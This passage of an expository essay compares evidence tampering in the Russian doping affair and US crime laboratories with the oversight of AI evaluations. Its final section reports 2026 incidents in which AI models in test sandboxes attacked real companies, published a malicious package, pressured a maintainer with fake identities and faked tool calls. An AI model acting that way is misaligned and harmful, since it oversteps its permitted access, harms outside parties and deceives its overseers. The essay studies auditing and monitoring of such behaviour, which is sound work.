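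Another drug test on the same bottles might only have confirmed the false result, because the urine in them was clean. The retained samples helped because investigators could measure things the original analysis had not covered. If the laboratory had discarded the bottles after reporting the negatives, it would have lost this evidence.

### The 2018 problem with a new bottle

Seals can also fail because of their design. In January 2018, the WADA-accredited laboratory in Cologne warned that it might be possible to open a new model of sample bottle by hand after freezing, which is routine for B samples. The Swiss manufacturer, Berlinger, had introduced the model a few months earlier and then stopped producing it. WADA advised testers to return to the previous model, and the organisers of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang did so the following month.

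A laboratory that handled the bottles made the discovery when they were already in use. The 2023 edition of WADA's testing standard requires an accredited institute independent of the manufacturer to test the sealing system before the bottles are used. The test must include whether the system survives storage at −80°C and at least three cycles of freezing and thawing, and it must be repeated whenever the manufacturer changes the material or the seal.

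Such tests can show that a bottle works under the conditions the institute tried. A skilled attacker with time and spare bottles might still find another way in, as the people behind the Sochi swaps did with an earlier model.

### Why arbitrators cleared 28 athletes

By early 2018, few people outside Russia doubted that the Sochi scheme existed. McLaren's *2nd IP Report* had found an "institutional conspiracy" across summer and winter sports. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) had sanctioned dozens of Russian athletes over the Sochi Games, and CAS heard 39 of their appeals in January.

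CAS announced on 1 February that it had upheld 28 appeals in full, annulling those athletes' sanctions and restoring their results. In the other 11 cases, it agreed that the athletes had broken the rules but replaced their lifetime Olympic bans with exclusion from the Pyeongchang Games alone.

The judges accepted that proof of a general swapping scheme was relevant but not enough to convict an individual. They had to be comfortably satisfied that the athlete was personally and knowingly involved in acts that contributed to the swap. They also held that more serious allegations require more persuasive evidence.

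The case against Zubkov met this test because of the salt and the DNA. The case against the cross-country skier Alexander Legkov failed it because CAS found the circumstantial evidence too weak to make up for the lack of direct evidence.

WADA and the IOC both objected. WADA (2018) expressed "serious concern" and pointed out that all 39 athletes had been part of Russia's systemic doping programme. IOC (2018) complained that the judges in the 28 cases had ignored the proven scheme and demanded more evidence than earlier CAS panels had.

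The complaint has some force, since a proven scheme makes it more likely that any particular athlete in it cheated, but this can't settle an individual case. Suppose investigators know that insiders opened 30 of 40 bottles but can't tell which ones. Each athlete's bottle has a 75% chance of having been opened. If officials punished all 40 athletes, they would punish ten whose bottles nobody had opened, and some of the other 30 might not have known about the swap.

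The same facts could still justify rejecting all 40 test results. To judge whether a sample is reliable, an organiser needs to ask only whether someone had the opportunity to replace it and whether the remaining evidence rules out a replacement. Blaming the athlete requires evidence of what that athlete did. BenchShield similarly distinguishes exposure from use.

The rulings also left open whether the 28 athletes were clean, because CAS found only that the evidence against them was insufficient. Where insiders had swapped a sample, the original urine could no longer be tested for drugs because it was gone.

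### The two copies of the Moscow database

The Moscow laboratory stored its results in a laboratory information management system (LIMS), a database of samples and the tests run on them. WADA wanted the data to check McLaren's findings, but Russian officials refused to hand it over. Alabama Public Radio (2017) reported in November that WADA had obtained an "enormous backup file" of the laboratory's testing data from January 2012 to August 2015. According to The New York Times, the file came from a whistleblower.

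WADA still wanted the original data, and in September 2018 it provisionally reinstated RUSADA, Russia's national anti-doping agency, on condition that WADA inspectors got access to the laboratory's data by 31 December. The Moscow Times (2019) reports that officials turned the inspectors away in December, saying their equipment was not certified under Russian law. The officials did not let an inspection team in until January, after the deadline.

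WADA could now compare the two versions, and they didn't match. Yuri Ganus, who then led RUSADA, thought the inconsistencies were too significant to be accidental. According to Sport Resolutions, Ganus said that the changes were mostly altered records and dates, and that nobody had erased large amounts of data. Altered records and dates are hard to spot in a single copy because the database still looks complete, but the earlier backup let investigators compare individual records.

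A difference between two copies doesn't show which one is false. Former laboratory staff were possible suspects too. Sports Integrity Initiative reports that WADA's compliance committee thought Rodchenkov's former deputy and the person who had managed the database might have accessed it remotely. But the last evidence of such access was from 9 June 2016, and Russia's Investigative Committee, which was running a criminal investigation into the affair, said a new system administrator had made remote access impossible from July. Any later changes therefore needed another explanation.

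WADA's investigators looked for one on the laboratory's disks. Russian officials claimed that the database server had used three of the disks constantly. Yet all the activity on each disk carried creation times from a single day, as Sports Integrity Initiative (2019) reports:

| Disk | Date of all recorded activity |
|---|---|
| ICR-1 | 6 July 2016 |
| ICR-2 | 5 July 2016 |
| ICR-3 | 14 August 2015 |

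The investigators concluded that constant use could not explain this pattern. Custody also mattered because the Investigative Committee had sealed off the laboratory's stored samples in June 2016 and had sole access to them for more than three years. It had cited its criminal investigation as the reason for not supplying the data.

According to an Inside the Games report that Athletics Illustrated republished, WADA's compliance committee found that someone had changed the database after WADA ordered Russia to hand it over, and that Russian authorities had fabricated evidence. Investigators based these findings on the earlier backup, the disks' timestamps and the history of who had access. Without the backup, they would have had far less basis for challenging the official version.

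The whistleblower's copy was useful because it was outside the officials' control. Keeping more copies inside the laboratory would probably not have helped. WADA's laboratory standard requires at least two independent, regularly updated backups, and software that records who changed a result, when and why, and keeps the original value. These rules protect against equipment failure and ordinary misconduct, but the standard allows a laboratory to store a backup on its own premises, where officials who alter the database could alter the backup too.

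A hash held by an outsider would have shown that the database had changed, but it could not have restored the missing results. A full copy can do both for the records it contains. But the records in WADA's copy ended in August 2015, and a doping case may also need the laboratory's instrument measurements, which are separate from the results in the database.

The tampering put in doubt the cases against 145 of the 298 athletes WADA had identified as having the most suspicious samples. A source told Inside the Games that some of these cases could be saved but many would fail. By September 2019, WADA had sent international sports federations 47 cases that it believed the manipulation had not affected.

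In December 2019, WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant with the Code for four years. The penalty barred Russian teams from using their flag and anthem at the Olympics and world championships. RUSADA disputed the decision. In December 2020, CAS upheld the finding of non-compliance but cut the period to two years.

RUSADA received the formal penalty because it had signed the Code and was answerable to WADA. But Ganus said the agency had no access to the laboratory's databases, so it could not have made or prevented the changes.

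## What forensic laboratories learned about accreditation and blind testing

The Sochi fraud needed accomplices at every stage, but in a police crime laboratory one dishonest analyst can falsify results alone, because the same person may open the evidence, run the instruments and write the report. Laboratories try to control this risk with custody records, outside accreditation and tests of their own staff.

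### How a crime laboratory tracks evidence

An officer who seizes a bag of white powder seals it in a numbered package, signs the seal and fills in a form. At the laboratory, the evidence unit checks the package against the form and enters it in a tracking system. Everyone who takes the package after that signs for it. The analyst usually cuts the package open away from the original seal, so that others can inspect the seal later, then removes a portion of the powder and reseals the rest.

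Paperwork can go wrong even when everyone is honest. Forward Resolutions' *Forensic Services Audit and Assessment Report* (2025), a consultant's review of Colorado's state crime laboratory, found that a significant share of the quality incidents it examined came from the evidence unit. Staff said some documentation errors surfaced only after the evidence reached the analysts. By then it is harder to tell whether the form is wrong or someone has mixed up two items.

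A custody record can't show what an authorised analyst did with an item, so laboratories also keep the instrument data and the analyst's notes. A second qualified person, the technical reviewer, checks them.

### Copying digital evidence

Simply starting a seized computer can change hundreds of files. ISO/IEC 27037, an international guideline from 2012, covers how to identify, collect, copy and preserve digital evidence. For an ordinary disk, the usual procedure has four steps:

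1. The examiner connects the disk through a write blocker, a device that lets read commands through and stops commands that would change the disk.
2. Software copies the whole disk, including areas that hold deleted files.
3. The examiner hashes the disk and the copy. Matching values show that the copy is exact.
4. The examiner stores the original and a master copy, and works only on further copies.

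Under the guideline, examiners should also document their work well enough for someone else to assess it and, where possible, repeat it. Repeating it isn't always possible because a running computer's memory changes while an examiner reads it, and some solid-state drives erase deleted data by themselves, even behind a write blocker. British police guidance allows examiners to work on original data when necessary, if they are competent to do so and can explain the effects.

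An AI evaluator who wants to preserve a running sandbox faces the same problem. Pausing and copying the virtual machine from the host disturbs less evidence than running a copying program inside it, where the agent may have altered the tools.

As with any hashed record, matching values can't reveal a result that someone deleted before the examiner copied the disk.

### What an accreditor examines

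Crime laboratories usually seek accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the same general standard that anti-doping laboratories must meet. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits Colorado's laboratory. *Colorado Bureau of Investigation 2019* contains the checklist that Davis (2019) completed for ANAB, with questions about impartiality, confidentiality, management, staff competence, premises and equipment. The assessor read policies and case records, interviewed staff, inspected equipment and watched analysts at work.

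The depth of the evidence varied. Davis examined training records and observed tests to decide whether analysts were competent. On whether the laboratory worked impartially, the evidence listed was a section of its quality manual and interviews with staff.

The accreditor ANAB (2023) states that its findings rest on a sample of the records, locations and staff available at the time. Forward Resolutions adds that accreditation does not certify individual analysts and cannot guarantee against error or intentional misconduct.

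Accreditation also covers only what its scope lists. ANAB's *Scope of Accreditation* (2023) for the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (CBI) laboratory names the standards and locations it covers. The bureau holds a separate accreditation as a police agency, which it received for the fourth consecutive time during a scandal over its DNA testing, according to Westword's *Amid Missy Woods Scandal and Rape Kit Backlog, CBI Honored*. Someone who read only that the bureau was "accredited" could easily have taken this as a judgment on its laboratory work.

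### Tests that analysts know about and tests they don't

Accredited crime laboratories must take regular proficiency tests, which, like WADA's, use samples with known contents. ANAB enforces this requirement. For example, *Colorado Bureau of Investigation 2021* (Murphy, 2021) recorded a violation because the firearms section at the bureau's Pueblo laboratory had used an alternative to the normal test in 2020 without ANAB's approval.

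In most of these tests, the analysts know that the sample isn't from a real case. Olson (2018), in *Houston in the Blind*, warns of the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know they are being watched. An open test can show that an analyst can get the right answer, but not that the analyst takes the same care on real cases. It also leaves much of the laboratory untested, because the sample doesn't arrive like a normal case.

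Houston's public crime laboratory tries to avoid both problems. Its quality staff prepare mock cases that look like real ones and send them through the normal workflow. The laboratory began with toxicology in September 2015 and added firearms and drug analysis by December (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015). It also had a second firearms examiner check evidence without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. By November 2016, the laboratory had extended the mock cases to biology and fingerprints (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016).

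From 2015 to 2018, the center submitted 973 blind samples, and analysts completed 901. They identified 51 of the completed samples (5.7%) as tests. The true share may be higher if some analysts recognised a test and didn't report it, but most of the samples seem to have passed as real work.

The blood alcohol programme shows why the mix of samples matters. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*, the center had submitted 317 blind cases by July 2018, of which 228 contained alcohol at one of five concentrations and 89 contained none. If every sample had been positive, an analyst who reported alcohol without testing for it would have looked more reliable than the analyst really was.

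The firearms results are harder to interpret. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 blind cases from December 2015 to June 2021, which produced 570 conclusions, none of them unsatisfactory. But in comparisons where the correct answer was either "same gun" or "different guns", examiners answered "inconclusive" 40.3% of the time.

The examiners made no errors if an inconclusive answer is acceptable, but they failed on two in five of these comparisons if it counts as a failure to find the available answer. The effective sample is also smaller than 570, because conclusions within a case are related. With no errors in 51 independent cases, the true share of cases with an error could still be almost 6% (3 ÷ 51).

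*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article on the Houston programme, argues that blind tests can supply the error rates that many forensic disciplines lack. US federal judges consider a method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. Evaluators of AI models could measure their transcript reviewers in the same way, by mixing in runs with known tampering and seeing how many the reviewers miss.

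### Three laboratory scandals

| | Massachusetts drug laboratory | Randox Testing Services, Manchester | Colorado Bureau of Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited | No | Yes | Yes |
| Period in question | 2003–2012, the chemist's whole employment | 2013–2017 | At least 2014–2023 |
| How it emerged | Missing entries in an evidence log | The company went to the police | An intern's research project |
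| Scale | More than 21,000 cases dismissed | About 10,000 cases to review | Altered or deleted data in at least 1,045 cases |

The three figures in the last row measure different things, so they don't rank the scandals by severity.

Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state laboratory in Boston, reported far more drug tests than her colleagues. She sometimes identified a drug by its appearance without testing it. In June 2011, staff discovered that she had taken 90 samples from the evidence store without signing for them, and she later forged a colleague's initials in the log. Managers were slow to tell anyone outside the laboratory, and the full extent of the fraud emerged only after the state police took over the laboratory in 2012. Dookhan pleaded guilty in 2013. In April 2017, the state's highest court dismissed drug cases that had relied on her work.

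Most powder that police submit as a suspected drug is one, so Dookhan's guesses would often have been correct. Blind samples of cocaine might therefore have made her look competent, but blind samples of harmless powder could have exposed her.

The suspected manipulation at Randox, a private company that tested samples for British police forces, involved quality-control data. Laboratories use these data to decide whether a batch of tests is valid, so changing them can make a failed batch look valid. Many of the cases involved drivers accused of taking drugs. The company told the police in January 2017, and forces then had to arrange new tests where enough of the sample remained.

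### How warnings failed in Colorado

Yvonne "Missy" Woods worked at the Colorado laboratory for 29 years and handled more than 10,780 cases, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado justices say access to Missy Woods data must be litigated* (2025). Authorities accused her of changing DNA data to conceal tampering, deleting data that showed she had not resolved problems with a test, and leaving tests out of case records. She told investigators she had changed data to finish cases faster, according to ABC News' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026).

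Technical review worked at first. The ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group, says reviewers found deleted data in Woods's cases in 2014 and again in 2018, and reported it to their superiors. Colorado Politics' *State crime lab debacle had earlier warnings of misconduct* (2024) states that after the 2018 report, Woods's managers sent her to counselling and suspended her from criminal cases, but she later returned to them.

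The bureau investigated Woods's past work fully only after an intern noticed an anomaly in it in September 2023, while studying the scientific value of certain swabs from sexual assault kits (Colorado Bureau of Investigation, *Report of Investigation*, 2024). By the end of that month, staff had identified more than 30 cases. The intern was examining one kind of evidence across many old cases, whereas a technical reviewer normally checks one case at a time.

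Staff told Forward Resolutions that the laboratory's former managers had valued quantity over thoroughness and treated the most productive analysts as stars. They also said people feared retaliation if they challenged favoured colleagues. These accounts come from interviews and surveys, and the firm did not review Woods's cases, so they can't establish why she cheated. But they help explain why nine years passed between the first warning and the investigation. OpenAI's responders similarly noticed the agents' message board before the July 2026 attack but did not stop the evaluations.

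In September 2026, the director of the Colorado Bureau of Investigation acknowledged that the bureau had missed signs for years and said it had made changes to prevent a repeat (Vaccarelli, 2026, *Colorado Bureau of Investigation director says department missed signs*).

Prosecutors charged Woods with 102 felonies in January 2025. JURIST's *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty in evidence-tampering scandal* (2026) reports that she pleaded guilty in June 2026 to cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant. On September 8, a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison. State officials estimated that dealing with her misconduct could cost more than $11 million. At least one murder conviction has been overturned, and the prosecutors in that case said they would seek a retrial.

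The count of 1,045 cases may be too low. In The Denver Focal's *ACLU Seeks Supreme Court Review of Colorado DNA Scandal, Alleges Years-Long Cover-Up* (2026), lawyers argue that some of the original instrument data no longer exists, partly because the bureau waited so long to act. Without that data, nobody can check whether Woods altered the results in the affected cases. An independent copy made when the instruments produced the data would have allowed that check.

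### Whether accreditation prevents misconduct

ANAB assessed the laboratory in 2019, a year after the bureau had suspended Woods over alleged data manipulation. The checklist included a directly relevant requirement that when an analyst rejects data, the record must show who rejected it, when and why. Davis looked at the laboratory's policy and some case records, spoke to staff and rated the laboratory as conforming. The only comment was that it would benefit from recording the date of rejection more clearly.

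The assessor may never have seen one of Woods's altered files. Even if the sample included one, a file with a well-concealed deletion looks complete. ANAB issued the laboratory's current scope of accreditation in July 2023, two months before the intern's discovery.

Laboratories usually know when assessors are coming and can tidy their records beforehand. They may satisfy a requirement with a good written policy that staff ignore. They also pay their accreditors, which gives accreditors a commercial reason to keep them as clients. None of this proves that ANAB was lenient in Colorado, but it limits how much reassurance a certificate can give.

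Accreditation still makes fraud easier to investigate. Laboratories must document their methods, so investigators can compare what an analyst did with what the method required, and must keep records that connect a result to a person, an instrument and a date. The technical reviewers who twice caught Woods were part of this kind of system, and their managers could have stopped her in 2014.

An accreditor can also impose a penalty that managers can't ignore. In 2021, ANAB acted on prosecutors' allegations that managers at Washington, D.C.'s public crime laboratory had concealed conflicting conclusions in a firearms case. It suspended and then withdrew the laboratory's accreditation.

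Withdrawing accreditation may be too severe a penalty to use often. Forward Resolutions says that if Colorado's laboratory lost its accreditation, it would have to stop issuing forensic reports and would lose access to the national DNA database. Every local DNA laboratory in Colorado would suffer too, because the state laboratory manages Colorado's part of that database, and regaining accreditation can take years. The bureau reassigned all its DNA staff to review old cases, partly to protect its accreditation, and current cases piled up. ANAB (2025) assessed the laboratory again after the scandal and repeated its warning that it had examined only a sample.

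Three scandals can't establish whether accreditation reduces misconduct. Two of the three laboratories were accredited, but so were 88% of publicly funded US crime laboratories in 2014, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. Most scandals could therefore occur in accredited laboratories even if accreditation helped. Accredited laboratories may also discover more misconduct because they keep better records. A fair comparison would need the rate of misconduct in similar laboratories with and without accreditation, including cases the laboratories had missed.

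The evidence suggests that accreditation doesn't reliably detect an insider who falsifies records. Blind tests are better suited to this but can also miss it. Woods had problems in about 9.7% of her cases. If an analyst altered data at that rate and received ten blind samples, the chance of altering at least one would be about 64% (1 − 0.903¹⁰ ≈ 0.64). The test would reveal this only if the alteration changed the reported answer or someone examined the underlying data, since an analyst who skips a required check may still report the right result.

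Accreditation and blind testing don't help if managers ignore the findings. Federal forensic grants under the Coverdell programme require an outside process for investigating serious misconduct. In a letter to the bureau, the Korey Wise Innocence Project and ACLU of Colorado (2024) alleged that the bureau had not met this requirement in Woods's case.

### When custody breaks, and the right to question the analyst

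A gap in the chain of custody doesn't automatically exclude evidence from a US trial. The prosecution must offer enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the prosecution says it is. Judges often expect a more complete chain for something easy to swap or contaminate, such as powder, than for a distinctive object with a serial number. If the judge admits the item, the defence can still argue that the gap makes it less convincing. Since 2017, federal rules have let a qualified person certify in writing that a digital copy's hash matches the original's, instead of testifying in every case.

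A laboratory report raises a further problem when the analyst who reached its conclusion does not testify, because the defense cannot question that person. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors had used analysts' sworn certificates, without their testimony, to prove that a substance was cocaine. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this violated the defendant's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. It rejected the argument that scientific testing was too neutral to need cross-examination, noting that an analyst may be dishonest or incompetent. It also said that prosecutors need not call everyone who handled the evidence. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Court limited prosecutors' ability to have a substitute expert present an absent analyst's findings.

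The certificates in *Melendez-Diaz* came from the state laboratory where Dookhan was then working. She continued her fraud for about two years after the ruling and testified in court without being exposed. Woods's guilty plea to perjury shows that an analyst can also lie under oath. Cross-examination works best when the defence has the raw data and knows about earlier complaints, and Colorado defendants have had to fight for both. The Denver Gazette (2026) reports that Colorado's Supreme Court ruled 5–1 in January that a trial judge could order an organisation outside the case to disclose information to the defence.

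Courts must also decide who bears the burden of proof after a laboratory has failed. That side will often lose if the original data is gone. In Massachusetts, judges presumed serious government misconduct in cases where Dookhan had signed the drug certificate, so those defendants didn't have to prove that she had mishandled their sample. The ACLU similarly wants Colorado to make the state show that Woods did not tamper with the evidence in a given case.

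Retesting can remove dependence on a dishonest analyst if enough untouched material remains. The Denver Focal's *Colorado Supreme Court to weigh Weld County DNA dismissal* (2026) describes a child sexual assault case that Woods originally worked on. Prosecutors say the new DNA results do not rely on her work. A judge nevertheless dismissed the case in August 2026, citing "outrageous government misconduct" by Woods and the bureau. All 23 of Colorado's elected district attorneys argue that a court should find that the misconduct harmed the particular defendant before dismissing a case. The state's Supreme Court will hear the case on January 13, 2027.

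## Who checks the evaluators: independence, shared contractors and emerging standards

Organisations that test AI models have no supervisor comparable to the accreditors that oversee crime laboratories. In summer 2026, three AI developers and their shared contractor learned that supposedly sealed test environments were open to the internet, but only after models had used them to attack real targets.

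### Four disclosures in one week

After OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs for signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three outside organisations. All six involved environments from Irregular, a security company that builds and runs tests for AI developers. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

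In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack had the same name as a real one. The model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

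OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that one of its models had exploited a real website from an Irregular environment, again because a fictional name matched a real domain. Meta followed with its own disclosure on August 5, according to a letter to the company from US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). A company spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving Meta's Muse Spark model internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026). Meta promised a full retrospective (Osmonbekov, 2026).

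The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

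None of these models had to defeat a safeguard to get online. In Irregular's tests, neither the contractor nor its customers knew that the network differed from what the prompts described, so anyone who relied on the results misunderstood the test conditions.

Reading transcripts was a poor way to find the fault because the attacks were rare. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. A reviewer who reads 1,000 runs at random would therefore have less than a 10% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). Testing the network before the first run could have revealed the open connection, and Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that might have prevented the incidents.

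Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. Anthropic (2026) later reported a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its original search had missed. Staff found those transcripts while assembling material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the attacks. In July it attributed them mainly to the models' belief that the targets were simulated. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing, and it is most concerned about Mythos 5.

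### One contractor with several customers

Irregular says its customers' disclosures stem from a single issue in one evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic's July report attributes its three incidents to three different scenarios. The accounts may be compatible if Irregular meant only the case of the matching names, which its post examines in detail. But Irregular does not say how many incidents there were in total. The computer scientist Alan Woodward objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

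When developers share a contractor, their test results are less independent than they look. Suppose any one contractor has a 5% chance of leaving a supposedly sealed environment open without noticing. If three developers use three unrelated contractors, the chance that all three environments have this fault is about 1 in 8,000 (0.05³ = 0.000125). If they all use the same environment from one contractor, the chance is 1 in 20.

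But replacing Irregular would not have prevented the summer's other failures. ComplexDiscovery points out that the company had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and AISI ran its own test.

### Scoring independence from 0 to 3

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes three scores for an auditor's independence, whereas professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. The principal score (P) depends on who controls the auditor. The substrate score (S) depends on how far the auditor's AI tools share models, software and hosting with the system under audit. The evidence score (E) depends on who could falsify the records without detection.

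| Score | Principal | Substrate | Evidence | Tampering that this evidence can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting | The agent's own account | Any, including the agent's edits to its record |
| 1 | A second team under the same management | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls | Rewriting by the operator, host or provider |
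| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records in a log with outside witnesses | Records that the provider fabricated before logging them |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared learned component, and a separate route to the data | Records from attested hardware | Compromise of the hardware or its keys |

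The overall grade is the lowest score, min(P, S, E), because an adversary needs only one weakness. An auditor under the company's control can approve a bad result no matter how well the logs are protected.

The July 2026 attack exposed a gap in the evidence scores. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat provider-controlled logs as protection against edits by the agent, but these logs don't stop an agent from faking tool output before it is recorded. An agent that takes over the log server also gains the operator's powers, which a score of 1 doesn't cover.

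A sound record can still be incomplete, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to show whether the observation finished, which cases it was drawn from, and what the auditor left out and why.

### Grading an in-house evaluation

Suppose a developer's safety team tests a new model before release. The team works under the same management as the people who built the model, so P is 1. The team uses the new model to review the transcripts, with the company's usual tools and servers, so S is 0. The company's staff can edit the stored logs, so E is 1. The grade is min(1, 0, 1) = 0, the same as if the model had assessed itself.

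If the team switches to a reviewing model and tools from another vendor, the scores become (1, 2, 1) and the grade rises to 1. Adding a witnessed log raises the scores to (1, 2, 2), but the grade stays at 1. To reach grade 2, the company must also hire an outside organisation to run the audit. That brings the scores to (2, 2, 2), the protocol's provisional minimum for high-risk systems.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how much an audit with scores of (1, 0, 1) would catch, using a company's purchasing agent as their example. They assume that the agent and a reviewer from the same model family each miss 10% of faults, and that 90% of those misses have a shared cause. Out of 1,000 faults:

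1. Both miss 90 for the shared reason.
2. Each misses another 10 of the remaining 910 independently, so both miss about 0.1 of these (10 × 10 ÷ 910).
3. The agent misses 100 in all, of which the reviewer also misses 90.1 and catches 9.9.
4. If an internal team reports 60% of what the reviewer catches, the audit brings about 5.9 of the 100 missed faults to light.

They estimate the shared-cause portion at 46% when the reviewer comes from another vendor. By the same calculation, the reviewer catches about 51 of the 100 faults and the team reports 31. In both cases, the audit finds none of the log entries that an operator has rewritten, because E is still 1.

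These inputs are assumptions, and the 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under the other values tested in the paper. The model also describes a system that overlooks faults, which fits honest mistakes better than tampering. The figure for another vendor has some empirical basis. It comes from a panel of nine judging models from seven families, whose votes were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Using a reviewer from a different company therefore reduces shared blind spots but doesn't remove them.

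Using the lowest score as the grade can also mislead. In the paper's model, an in-house audit with scores of (1, 3, 3) gets a lower grade than an outside audit with (2, 2, 2), but it reveals at least 51.6% of every kind of fault tested, compared with at least 45.8% for the outside audit. Evaluators should publish all three scores so that readers can see such differences.

### How much assurance an audit can give

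*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classifies audits of whole companies by how much confidence they can support. Its cost estimates are rough.

| Assurance level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What the audit may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
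| 3: High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody anticipated |

They recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think the two higher levels are not yet feasible.

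At level 2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations. This goes further than the outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, in which assessors commented on the company's methods and results for one costly test but did not repeat it. A rerun can expose invented or selectively reported scores. But if the company's test environment is faulty and the auditors reuse it, they will reproduce its faults.

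Cryptographic protection for logs appears only at levels 3 and 4, although evaluators could start hashing their logs now.

The proposal's independence safeguards mostly come from financial auditing. Lead auditors may not hold shares in the company, and their pay may not depend on the findings. Audit firms must disclose conflicts of interest, keep auditing separate from consulting, and avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other professions often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues think AI auditors may need a higher cap because there are so few frontier developers. They also want waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor.

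An auditor may still go easy on a company to win its next contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors, and their level 3 requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company. Several of these researchers work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in greater demand for audits.

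### The terms for outside investigators

The METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face attack meets some of these conditions. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they agreed on the scope with the company, relied on transcripts it supplied, had no direct access to its infrastructure, and let it redact non-public information from their report.

Working unpaid removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the investigators still needed OpenAI's goodwill to get access, and may need it again. The agreed scope is a more serious limit because investigators may have to follow evidence into areas nobody expected at the start. At level 3, auditors may examine anything that concerns them.

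Without access to the infrastructure, the investigators couldn't collect their own copy of the records. Redaction is easier to justify. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies may publish shortened reports, as long as the board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the full text. If nobody outside the company sees the full text, readers can't tell whether a deletion protects a trade secret or the company's reputation.

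On the three-score scale, the investigation's principal score is about 2, although the scale has no entry for unpaid auditors, and its evidence score is 1. Its substrate score is at most 1, and 0 for agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model also did most of the reading. The overall grade is therefore 0. Yet the investigators found faked tool calls that OpenAI's own report did not address. A low grade means readers must take more on trust, but the findings may still be correct and important.

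METR's agreement with Anthropic appears broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks and the parties can extend it, whereas Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident. METR may soon have examined OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, so an error in its methods could affect all three reviews.

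### Official guidance on automated tests

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* covers automated tests of language models. Under this guidance, evaluators should keep full logs of both the tested model and any judging model, and record the model version, provider, exact code version, settings and whether safeguards were on. They should also label each log as a trial or final run, which makes it harder to pass off a favourable trial as the official result.

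The guidance treats cheating as a fault to look for during debugging. It recommends switching off internet access where the test doesn't need it, sandboxing carefully, and using language models to scan transcripts. Evaluators should check the scanners against a sample that people have labelled.

This voluntary guidance gives sound advice on keeping records, but the advice doesn't include protecting them from later alteration. An evaluator could follow all of it and still have an evidence score of 1. The guidance also leaves out agentic evaluations, where most of the tampering in 2026 occurred, though it says that many of its practices apply to them.

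### What the law requires in December 2026

The binding rules apply mainly to developers. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to document adversarial testing. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which gives the details. According to the international network's guidance, the code calls for evaluations that are reproducible and valid both within the test and beyond it.

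The Act also has a logging rule, but it covers the operation of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the rule doesn't require tamper-evident logs. In June 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

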